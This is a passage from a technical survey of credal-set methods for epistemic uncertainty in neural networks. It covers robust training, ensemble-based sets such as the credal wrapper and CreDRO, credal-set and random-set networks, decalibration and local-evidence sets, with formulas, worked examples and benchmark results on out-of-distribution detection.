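These results largely support the earlier warning of Hu and colleagues, this time in neural networks. On three of the four tasks, the χ² and KL balls gained at most four points over ERM, and CVaR did worse than ERM. On the fourth, BiasedSST, both CVaR and the KL ball helped. RP-DRO did better than all three methods. It nearly matched group DRO on FDCL18, but lost five points of average accuracy there. On Waterbirds, its lead over the KL ball was within the variation between runs. On CelebA, it remained 33 points behind group DRO, so a learned adversary does not replace knowledge of the groups.

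Part of RP-DRO's advantage over the fixed sets comes from its robustness to wrong labels. When Michel and colleagues gave each label in BiasedSST a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one, average accuracy dropped by about 20 points for networks trained with CVaR, χ² or KL sets, and by about 5 for RP-DRO. The worst-case weights in the fixed sets depend only on the loss, and a wrong label produces a high loss, so mislabelled examples get large weights. RP-DRO sets the weights with a network, which can't single out randomly mislabelled examples in the same way because they share no pattern for it to learn.

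A large enough adversary could eventually learn the individual errors too, and its weights would then approach those of the KL ball. Michel and colleagues suspected that the simultaneous updates prevent this, and tested the idea on a small problem with two domains by letting the adversary take extra steps between classifier updates. Accuracy on the worse domain fell as the extra steps increased, most of all with the largest adversary. RP-DRO therefore works better when the adversary stays short of the true maximum. The classifier then minimises a loss lower than the upper expectation over the stated set. Whether such approximate worst cases can still be coherent is a question for the theory of imprecise probability.

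## Predictive sets from several networks

Robust training changes a network's parameters, but the network still returns a single probability vector for each input. The most direct way to get a set of predictions is to train several networks and collect their vectors, as in the earlier example with three networks and one image. An engineer who does this has to decide which distributions besides these vectors belong in the set, and what should make the networks differ.

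### The hull and the box

The *convex hull* of M forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_M$ contains all their mixtures. The *box* contains every distribution that keeps each label's probability between the lowest and the highest forecast for that label:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{hull}} = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,p_i \;:\; \pi_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i = 1\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{box}} = \Big\{p\in\Delta_{K-1} \;:\; \min_i p_{i,k}\le p_k\le \max_i p_{i,k}\ \text{ for every } k\Big\}.$$

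The three networks gave (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for the labels A, B and C. Their hull is a triangle with one network at each corner. The box is a pentagon with the same three corners and two more, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and its area is 1.75 times as large. No mixture of the networks gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), because only network 2 puts the probability of A as low as 0.5. A mixture with 0.5 for A must therefore be network 2 alone, which gives C only 0.1.

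The extra corners matter once each label has a loss. If the loss is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, the expected loss is 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 under the three networks, so the highest over the hull is 1.0. The highest over the box comes from starting every label at its lower bound, (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), and assigning the remaining 0.3 to the labels with the highest loss first. C takes 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and B takes 0.1. The result is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with an expected loss of 1.1. The lowest expected loss is 0.5 over both sets. The two sets also have the same probability bounds for every event, because with three labels an event is either one label or everything except one label. With two labels, the hull and the box are the same interval.

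Most of the methods below measure epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, is zero when one label is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. In the example, network 1's forecast has the lowest entropy in both sets, 1.16 bits. The highest entropy is 1.44 bits in the hull and 1.50 in the box, so the uncertainty is 0.28 bits for the hull and 0.34 for the box. The usual measure for an ensemble without a set, the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts, is 0.09 bits.

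Searching the box takes less computation than searching the hull when there are many networks. Finding the highest entropy in the box means optimizing over K probabilities however many networks there are, whereas the hull requires a search over M mixing weights that recomputes the mixture at each step. With ensembles of five networks, Wang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a set of test images in 308 seconds using the hull and 124 seconds using the box.

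### Sources of disagreement

Networks that start from different random parameters end up different, and engineers already train groups of them, called *deep ensembles*, to average their forecasts. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the lowest and highest probability that the networks give each outcome. This *credal wrapper* needs no new training, and *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for such methods, applies it to an existing ensemble of ten networks. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues argue that most studies average at most five forecasts, too few to represent everything training could have produced, and that averaging can hide a minority forecast that is right. In their example, three forecasters put the probability of rain at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average favours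 cloud, while the interval for rain runs from 0.1 to 0.7.

Many applications need a single forecast. The credal wrapper produces one by moving each label's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three networks, the lower bounds sum to 0.7 and so do the interval widths, so the fraction is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The resulting forecast is (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), close to the networks' average of (0.600, 0.233, 0.167). With a thousand labels the entropy search becomes slow, so the wrapper keeps the most probable labels and merges the rest into one.

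Each outlying forecast enlarges a box or a hull. In *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification*, Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025) let the user discard outlying forecasts before building the set. For each input, their method computes a representative distribution, ranks the forecasts by their distance from it, drops the most distant fraction α and takes the hull of the rest. If the representative is the average and the distance is total variation, the three networks' forecasts are 0.10, 0.17 and 0.13 from the average. Dropping a third of them removes network 2's forecast, and the upper probability of B falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

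Trimming keeps one badly trained network from enlarging every set, but one network's disagreement with the others can also be the only sign that an image is unusual. The experiments in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* use the method with ten networks and α set to zero, because this setting had worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs in earlier comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues also intended the method for other uses, including classifiers that can withhold a prediction.

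Random starts may also produce too little variety. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, point out that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster around the best-fitting network. Their method, CreRL, deliberately includes networks that fit less well:

1. Train a reference network as well as possible and compute its likelihood, the probability it gives to all the training labels together.
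2. Choose the lowest acceptable ratio α between a member's likelihood and the reference's, and space the members' targets evenly from α towards 1. With four members and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
3. Before training each member, add 100 to its score for one label, moving to the next label for the next member.
4. Train each member until its ratio reaches its target, then stop.

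The third step initializes each member to assign nearly all its probability to a different label. If there are at least as many members as labels, the initial set is the whole simplex, and it shrinks as the members learn. With ordinary starting values, all members begin near the uniform distribution, so the set is tiny before training. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues then form a box because it makes the entropy search easier, though they concede that it is larger than necessary. The version that best detected unfamiliar images had α = 1, where all the targets coincide, so stopping the members at different levels did not contribute to its result.

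In a *Bayesian neural network* the parameters have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The engineer chooses a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood of the data to give a posterior. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) object to relying on one arbitrary prior and one arbitrary likelihood. They choose several of each, for example two normal distributions with different means and spreads as priors, and allow all mixtures of them. Bayes' rule turns a mixture of priors into a mixture of the corresponding posteriors, though with different weights, so one network for each pair of prior and likelihood is enough, or six networks for two priors and three likelihoods. Exact posteriors usually cannot be computed, so the method fits a simpler distribution to each one. The predictive set consists of the fitted networks' predictions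 and all mixtures of those predictions.

With this method, the spread specifically measures how much the forecast depends on modelling assumptions that the data did not settle. The method requires training a collection of Bayesian networks, and training even one takes a lot of computation. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues recommend their method for safety-critical systems and non-Bayesian methods when speed is the priority.

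### A different assumed shift for each network

None of the methods so far uses the uncertainty sets of robust training. CreDRO, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, builds its ensemble out of them. They object that random starts mostly reveal how sensitive the optimisation is to chance. A user cares more about how far future data may depart from the training data, so they make the networks differ in the departure they allow for. Each network minimises CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction δ of cases, at its own level:

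$$\delta_i = \delta_G + (1-\delta_G)\,\frac{i-1}{M-1}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,M.$$

The engineer chooses only $\delta_G$, the level of the most cautious network, which is 0.5 by default. With five networks, the levels are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. A smaller δ allows every reweighting that a larger one does, plus others, so the uncertainty sets are nested. At δ = 1 no reweighting is possible, so the last network gets ordinary training.

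Training uses the batch shortcut for CVaR described earlier. For each network, the program sorts the batch by that network's losses and updates the network only on the fraction $\delta_i$ with the highest losses. From a batch of 128, the five networks keep 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples. If all five had the eight losses from the earlier example, they would minimise averages of 1.05, 0.88, 0.77, 0.67 and 0.60, the last of which is the mean of all eight. Each network can have any standard design. The sorting adds little time. Five networks took 6,568 seconds to train, against 6,260 for a plain ensemble.

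At prediction time, each network outputs its probabilities for the new input. CreDRO forms the box from the minimum and maximum probability of each label, then reports the difference between the highest and lowest entropy within the box. It uses the uncertainty sets only during training, and a user can't infer the assumed shift from the box.

### Unfamiliar images

Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty for a photograph, so tests of these methods are indirect. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a method is applied to a mix of images from the same source as the training data and images from another dataset, and it should assign higher uncertainty to those from the other dataset. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a random image from the other dataset gets higher uncertainty than a random image from the training source, and guessing scores 50 per cent.

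Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks of the type ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The outside images were house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), objects from other classes (CIFAR-100), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs from ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over three runs. The row for Credal Bayesian Deep Learning comes from Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, and the CreDRO experiment copies their set-up.

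| Method | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Credal Bayesian Deep Learning | 90.7 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Credal ensembling, no trimming | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
| CreRL, α = 1 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| CreDRO networks without a set | 95.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
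| CreDRO | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

CreDRO has the highest score on all five datasets, by 0.7 to 2.1 points over the best of the other credal methods. The row "CreDRO networks without a set" gives the same networks' scores under the ordinary ensemble measure, which separates the effect of training from the effect of the set. The change in training adds about one point to the plain ensemble's score on every dataset. Forming the box and measuring its entropy range adds another 0.9 to 2.4 points. Applying the box to the plain ensemble adds about as much on Places365, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, but only about half as much on SVHN and 0.1 points on ImageNet. Going from five networks to 20 raises CreDRO's scores by 0.8 to 1.3 points, about as much as the change in training. Even with five networks, CreDRO scores higher than the plain ensemble with 20 on every dataset.

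Credal Bayesian Deep Learning may have scored low because its members labelled only about 87 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 94 per cent for members of the plain ensemble. The averaged predictions of the CreDRO networks were correct for 96.4 per cent of the images, compared with 95.7 per cent for the plain ensemble, and CreDRO's averaged probabilities were slightly closer to the observed frequencies.

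Wang and colleagues also ran CreDRO with the hull in place of the box. The box scored higher every time, by 0.4 to 1.0 points with five networks and by 0.2 to 0.4 with 20. They attribute this to the box's extra distributions, which raise uncertainty more for outside images than for familiar ones. With five networks, the average for familiar images rises by 6 per cent. The extra distributions, which no mixture of the networks supports, therefore help to tell the two kinds of image apart. That doesn't make them plausible forecasts, and someone who bases a decision on the highest expected cost would do worse because of them, as in the example with costs of 1.0 and 1.1.

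In a further test, the outside images were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five strengths. CreDRO again did better than its own networks without a set. But on CIFAR-100, detection didn't improve steadily as the damage got worse.

### Wrong labels and unseen scanners

A method that trains on the examples with the highest losses may select mislabelled ones, and these badly hurt CVaR in the earlier tests on film reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore corrupted 10 or 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained ensembles of five. At 20 per cent, CreDRO scored 88.9 on house numbers and 82.9 on ImageNet, against 83.7 and 80.8 for the credal wrapper. These scores were lower than with clean labels, by about 8 and 7 points for CreDRO and 10 and 8 for the wrapper. On clothes, CreDRO scored 89.8, well below the 93.3 of credal deep ensembles,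 whose networks output the bounds directly.

With 20 per cent wrong labels, the most selective network (δ = 0.5) classified 85.4 per cent of the clean test images correctly, compared with 83.8 per cent for the network with δ = 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss on a mislabelled example fluctuates during training while the loss on a rare kind of image stays high, so the selection picks the rare images more consistently. They do not report how many mislabelled examples it kept. The lower limit of 0.5 on δ probably also helps, because every network still trains on at least half of each batch.

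The most realistic test used Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, where the task is to tell whether an image shows a tumour. The training images came from three Dutch medical centres that used scanners from one manufacturer. The 255,968 test images came from two other centres that used scanners from two other manufacturers. Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-34 networks and measured accuracy after discarding the most uncertain test images. With two labels the set is a single interval, and they used its width as the measure of uncertainty.

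CreDRO had the best accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. It also led when the gain was measured as a share of each method's original errors, so the result doesn't just reflect more accurate networks. With credal deep ensembles, accuracy fell as more images were discarded, which means that their uncertainty tended to be higher on images they classified correctly. The only other method in this test was the plain ensemble. Because the credal wrapper wasn't included, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from using an interval.

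### Ignorance or the designer's choice

The spread of an ensemble's predictions depends on what its designer varied. CREDENCE, a text classifier presented by Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, estimates attributes such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Its five small add-on networks share one frozen language model and differ in size, in how much of their input is randomly switched off during training, and in how they summarise the text. The lowest and highest of their five probabilities form an interval. A designer who chose more similar sizes could get narrower intervals from the same data, and no choice of sizes can recover information that the shared model misses. The spread still correlated with actual errors on restaurant reviews, at 0.25 for one version of CREDENCE and 0.20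 for a deep ensemble.

Wang and colleagues accept that the variation is a choice and argue that it should therefore correspond to a stated assumption about future data. In CreDRO, each network represents one assumed degree of shift. They space the degrees evenly because, without further knowledge, none is more plausible than another. As evidence, they cite the test scores and a control that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples instead of those with high losses. With 20 per cent wrong labels, the control scored 83.8 on house numbers, no better than the credal wrapper and 5 points below CreDRO, so arbitrary variation was not enough. However, the control's networks were also less accurate, averaging 82.7 per cent against 84.7 per cent for CreDRO's, which could account for part of the gap.

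Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on whether assumed shifts explain the whole gain. The CreDRO network with δ = 1 gets ordinary training, so it should perform like any member of the plain ensemble, but on CIFAR-10 it classified 95.6 per cent of the test images correctly, while the plain members averaged 94.3 per cent. Something besides the selection of hard examples must have differed between the two ensembles, and more accurate networks may well have better uncertainty estimates. The scores also hardly changed when $\delta_G$ rose to 0.9, where every network trains on at least 115 of the 128 examples in a batch and the assumed shifts are slight. On familiar images, CreDRO's intervals were narrower on average than those of the credal wrapper (0.018 against 0.021), although its networks train under more varied assumptions.

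The assumed shifts are also limited in what they can represent. CVaR only reweights training examples, and reweighting images from one manufacturer's scanners cannot produce an image from another's. On Camelyon17, disagreement about hard training images worked as a stand-in for disagreement about new images, but it might not work for a different kind of change.

Detection AUROC can't be used to judge whether the sets are right, because it depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Multiplying all of them by ten would leave it unchanged. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether the probabilities in a set fit the observed outcomes.

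## Networks that output the bounds themselves

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times the computation of one network, both in training and at each prediction. A single network can produce a set in one pass if its last layer returns bounds instead of probabilities, or if a program computes bounds from its ordinary output. Something other than disagreement between networks must then determine the width of the set.

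### Two outputs per label

An ordinary classifier computes one score for each label. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. In 2024, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, changed only this last step. Their *Credal-Set Neural Network* computes a midpoint $m_k$ and a half-length $h_k \ge 0$ for each label k, so the score of the label runs from $m_k-h_k$ to $m_k+h_k$. The *interval softmax* converts these ranges into lower and upper probabilities:

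$$\underline{q}_k = \frac{e^{m_k-h_k}}{e^{m_k-h_k}+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{m_j}}, \qquad \overline{q}_k = \frac{e^{m_k+h_k}}{e^{m_k+h_k}+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{m_j}}.$$

Each bound on a label's probability is the softmax value when that label's score moves to one end of its range and the other scores stay at their midpoints. With midpoints of 2, 1 and 0 for the labels A, B and C and half-lengths of 0.5, the probability intervals are 0.55 to 0.77 for A, 0.16 to 0.35 for B and 0.06 to 0.14 for C. The predictive set contains every probability distribution that lies within these intervals. It is never empty because it contains the softmax of the midpoints, here (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

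Applying the ordinary softmax separately to the lower and upper ends can produce a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound. Suppose A's score runs from 1 to 3, while B and C have fixed scores of 1 and 0. The lower ends then give B a probability of 0.42, and the upper ends give it 0.11. The interval softmax prevents such reversals, although that alone does not show that its bounds are coherent.

The extra outputs add little to the network's size or running time. On ImageNet, which has a thousand labels, they increased the size of a ResNet50 from 25.6 to 27.6 million parameters and the time per image from 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds.

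### What the loss does to the width

The training loss has one term for each bound. For a batch of n examples with labels $y_i$, let H be the fraction δ of examples whose correct label has the smallest lower probability. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \overline{q}_{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{\delta n}\sum_{i\in H}\log \underline{q}_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The first term applies ERM to the upper bounds, and the second applies the batch version of CVaR to the lower bounds. Wang and colleagues call the upper bound optimistic, because it is trained as if future data will follow the training distribution, and the lower bound pessimistic, because it is trained for future data that resemble the hardest training examples. The interval between them should widen on inputs unlike most of the training data.

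The gradients of the loss only partly support this argument. Increasing the half-length for the correct label raises its upper bound and lowers its lower bound. For an easy example, only the first term counts, so a wider interval reduces the loss. For an example in H, a wider interval reduces the first term at a rate of $1-\overline{q}$ and increases the second at a rate of $(1-\underline{q})/\delta$. The second rate is always larger, so a narrower interval reduces the loss. Training therefore favours narrow intervals on the hard examples, which are supposed to represent the shift, and wide intervals on the easy ones. At δ = 1, every example is in H, so training favours narrow intervals everywhere. Wang and colleagues observed that the bounds do collapse to single values at this setting.

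The loss also does not control the intervals of the wrong labels. The interval softmax keeps the other scores at their midpoints, so the half-length for B does not affect the loss on an image of an A.

Intervals can still widen on unfamiliar images simply because the network is less confident there, even if the half-lengths never change. With two labels and a half-length of 0.5, the probability of the likelier label runs from 0.9985 to 0.9994 if the midpoints are 7 apart. If the midpoints are equal, the probability of either label runs from 0.38 to 0.62. A single forecast already shows this low confidence. Hard training examples also include ambiguous images, for which the right answer is an even forecast and not a wide set. No ordinary loss rewards the right width, so the evidence for the method has to come mostly from tests.

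### Tests of credal-set networks

Wang and colleagues trained 15 credal-set and 15 ordinary ResNet50 networks, with δ = 0.5, and drew 15 different ensembles of five from each group. A *credal deep ensemble* averages its members' lower bounds and their upper bounds separately, so disagreement between members doesn't widen the interval. If one network puts the probability of A between 0.8 and 0.9 and another puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, the average interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, which is as narrow as either original interval.

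The table gives AUROC in per cent for telling outside images from familiar ones. ImageNet-O contains photographs that people selected to fool ImageNet classifiers.

| Training images | Outside images | Plain ensemble | Credal deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 89.6 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 73.8 | 78.6 |
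| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 65.0 | 67.8 |

Accuracy on familiar images also rose, by half a point or less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by almost four points on CIFAR-100. With two other architectures, VGG16 and a vision transformer, detection improved by 4 to 11 points on CIFAR-10.

The size of the sets depended heavily on δ. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.97 cut the average epistemic uncertainty of CIFAR-10 test images from 0.36 bits to 0.02, with most of the drop between 0.5 and 0.625. Detection of Tiny-ImageNet images stayed between 88.3 and 89.9 per cent across this range. Wang and colleagues present this as robustness to the choice of δ, but it also means that the tests provide almost no basis for judging which set width is right.

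Later results for the credal deep ensemble were weaker. In the CreDRO experiments, Wang and colleagues compared ensembles of 20 smaller networks on CIFAR-10. The credal deep ensemble scored 94.3 against house numbers, slightly below the plain ensemble's 94.8, but it beat the plain ensemble on scenes, CIFAR-100 objects and clothes. When 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, it had the lowest score of all the methods on house numbers, 81.0, and the highest on clothes.

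The method failed in a more basic way when they trained a different type of network, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-100 and tested it on damaged images. The intervals were so narrow that the search for the highest and lowest entropy in the set became unreliable, so they left the method out of the comparison. The original experiments had used CIFAR-100 without this problem, so the network or the training must matter as well as the data. One possible cause is the push towards narrow intervals on hard examples.

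The loss also makes sense only if each training example has exactly one correct label, because the bounds for the different labels do not add up to 1. An engineer therefore cannot use this loss to train on split votes from several annotators.

### Nodes in a graph

In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) applied the credal layer to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as web pages connected by links. A graph network describes each node by a vector, and each layer mixes that vector with those of the node's neighbours. Mixing helps when neighbours tend to share a label but blurs the information when they don't. Tolloso and Bacciu therefore gave the credal layer the vectors from all the network's layers, joined end to end.

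The interval softmax they print also differs, because it moves the other scores to the opposite ends of their ranges. With the scores from the earlier example, A's interval becomes 0.42 to 0.84, almost twice as wide as before.

They hid some classes during training and tested whether nodes of those classes received higher uncertainty. The table gives AUROC in per cent. For the credal network, epistemic uncertainty is again the entropy range of the set, and aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest entropy in it. Neighbouring nodes tend to differ in the first four graphs and to be alike in the last two.

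| Graph | Ensemble, aleatoric | Ensemble, epistemic | Credal network, aleatoric | Credal network, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 74.0 | 30.2 | 72.4 | 77.7 |
| Squirrel | 58.3 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 77.0 |
| ArXiv | 58.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Patents | 48.2 | 60.4 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Coauthor | 95.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| Reddit2 | 58.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

Tolloso and Bacciu report the best result on all four graphs with unlike neighbours, but only if one picks the better of the two measures, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, for each graph. On ArXiv and Patents, the better measure was aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty, which the set is meant to add, beat the ensemble's on only two of the six graphs. A user who does not know the hidden classes also cannot tell in advance which measure will work.

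On Chameleon and Squirrel, the two graphs where the set helped, both the training and the joined vectors mattered. A credal layer that used only the last layer's vector scored about 10 points lower on epistemic uncertainty. Sets built from an ordinary ensemble scored 29.5 on Chameleon, far worse than guessing, and 53.7 on Squirrel, about the same as guessing.

### Probability for sets of labels

Someone may be sure that an image shows a cat or a dog without being able to divide the probability between them. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, build on a theory from the 1960s and 1970s, by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, that can express this directly. It gives a *mass* to sets of labels as well as to single labels. Masses are non-negative and add up to 1. The *belief* in a set S is the total mass of the sets inside it:

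$$\text{Bel}(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} m(T).$$

Suppose the masses are 0.5 on {A}, 0.4 on {A, B} and 0.1 on {C}. The belief in A is 0.5, the belief in B is 0 and the belief in "A or B" is 0.9. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each set of labels at least its belief. Here that means every way of dividing the mass of 0.4 between A and B, from (0.9, 0, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Dividing each mass equally among its labels gives the centre of the set, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), known as the *pignistic* distribution. Manchingal and colleagues use it to pick a label, and they measure epistemic uncertainty by the width of the interval for that label, which is 0.4 here.

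The difficulty is the number of sets. Ten labels have 1,024 subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Manchingal and colleagues keep all the single labels and add K larger sets, which they choose before training:

1. Run the training images through an already trained ResNet50 and reduce the features of each image to three numbers.
2. Fit a normal distribution to each class and draw the ellipsoid that covers 95 per cent of it.
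3. Score each set of classes by how much their ellipsoids overlap, the volume of the intersection divided by that of the union.
4. Keep the K sets with the highest scores, and stop the search when larger sets no longer change the list.

The experiments used 20 sets for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet, where selecting them took an hour. Too many sets made training harder, and a short list often gave better results than using all the subsets. However, the list reflects which classes look alike in the training data, so it may have no set containing all the classes that the network can't distinguish between for an unfamiliar image.

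The network has one output for each set on the list, and the output is the belief in that set. The target is 1 if the set contains the correct label and 0 otherwise. With b(S) for the target, $\hat b(S)$ for the output and $\mathcal{O}$ for the list, the loss for one example is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal{O}}\big[b(S)\log\hat b(S)+(1-b(S))\log(1-\hat b(S))\big]$$

plus two small penalties, one for negative masses and one for masses that add up to more than 1. The penalties are necessary because the network computes each belief separately. If it returns 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.8 for {A, B}, the mass of {A, B} is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is impossible. After training, the program sets any remaining negative mass to zero and assigns whatever is missing from the total to the set of all labels. In the example, {A, B} drops to zero and the set of all labels receives 0.1.

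With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when each output equals the true probability that the label is in the set. These probabilities are additive, so all the mass is on single labels and the credal set is one point. Ignorance should disappear as data accumulate, but this means that mass on larger sets comes from imperfect fitting, and the loss does not make the amount of that mass match the network's actual ignorance.

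Manchingal and colleagues compared a single random-set network with an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks and several Bayesian methods. All were ResNet50s trained on the same schedule. The random-set network had the highest accuracy on every dataset, including 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 79.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 92.7 and 78.8 per cent for the ensemble. It took 1.9 milliseconds per image, the same as the ordinary network. In detecting out-of-distribution images, its AUROC was 94.9 on house numbers and 60.4 on ImageNet-O, compared with 93.8 and 55.4 for the ensemble.

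Those detection scores use the entropy of the pignistic distribution, which is a single forecast, so they do not test the set. The widths, which are more direct evidence, averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.26 on house numbers and 0.59 on photographs of landscapes and buildings. On ImageNet, the average was 0.24 for familiar images and only slightly higher, at 0.27, for ImageNet-O. Manchingal's thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning*, extends the method to language models and to recognising the weather for autonomous racing cars.

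### Stretching one trained network

Both kinds of network need special training, which is impractical for very large models. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, start from a finished network and work only with its scores. They add a number $c_k$ to the score $z_k(x)$ of each label, the same number for every input, which changes the probabilities to

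$$p_k(x;c) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)+c_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)+c_j}}.$$

*Decalibration* pushes these probabilities as far as the training data allow. As in CreRL, a forecast counts as plausible if the training labels keep at least a fraction α of the likelihood they had under the best fit. The upper bound for label k is therefore

$$\overline{p}_k(x) = \max_c\; p_k(x;c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log p_{y_i}(x_i;c)-\log p_{y_i}(x_i;0)\big]\ \ge\ \log\alpha,$$

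and the lower bound is the minimum under the same condition. Finding the maximum is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Finding the minimum is not, and may require a search over the whole boundary of the allowed region.

Hofman and colleagues avoid this search by shifting one label's score at a time. The allowed shifts form an interval from $t_k^-$ to $t_k^+$, and the program finds each end by bisection. For a network with K labels, this gives 2K numbers, which the program computes once and reuses for every input. If 100 training examples are split evenly between two labels and the network always forecasts 50 per cent, the probability of the first label can range from 0.44 to 0.56 at α = 0.5. With 10,000 such examples, this range narrows to between 0.494 and 0.506.

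The method needs no training beyond the original network's, whereas the ensembles it was compared with needed about ten networks. It also works for models that few users could retrain. Hofman and colleagues applied it to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, and to CLIP, which matches images with text.

The votes of many human annotators on each CIFAR-10 test image served as the true distribution for measuring coverage. Decalibration achieved a better trade-off between coverage and narrow intervals than the credal wrapper, credal-set networks and Credal Bayesian Deep Learning. By changing α, a user could reach almost any point on that trade-off, while most of the other methods could reach only part of the range. In an experiment with TabPFN, using the uncertainty of the sets to choose which examples to label next worked better than choosing at random.

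Such a set reflects how much the training data as a whole constrain the scores, but not how much data there was near a particular image. If p is the network's forecast for a label and t the allowed shift, the bound is $p\,e^t/(1-p+p\,e^t)$, which depends on the input only through p. Two images with the same forecast therefore always get the same set, so the set still doesn't distinguish a forecast of (0.5, 0.5) made after ten thousand similar images from one made after none.

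### Evidence near the input

Löhr and colleagues address this in the method that supplies the credal sets for their risk-averse decisions. They also use one trained network and one pass, but they keep the internal features of all the training images. For a new image x, each training image gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar its features are. The weights for each label add up to the evidence for that label, and e(x) is the total. The shares of the labels form a local estimate $\hat p$, and the set contains every distribution p with

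$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}.$$

They then form the box around this ball. The two 50/50 forecasts now get different sets. With two labels and α = 0.95, the interval runs from 0.495 to 0.505 for total evidence of 1,000 and from 0.10 to 0.90 for total evidence of 0.1.

Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes decalibration and the ensemble methods, all with ResNet-18 networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

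| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 92.0 |
| CreDRO | 91.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 92.0 |
| Decalibration | 85.9 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
| Local evidence | 93.1 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

Decalibration scores 5 to 6 points below the credal wrapper, a larger gap than Hofman and colleagues suggested when they called ensembles' scores "slightly higher". CreDRO led the wrapper in its own tests but does not here. The local method leads in every comparison, but detection suits it particularly well because it explicitly compares each image with the training data. Löhr and colleagues themselves cite the objection that uncertainty about a label differs from uncertainty about where an image came from.

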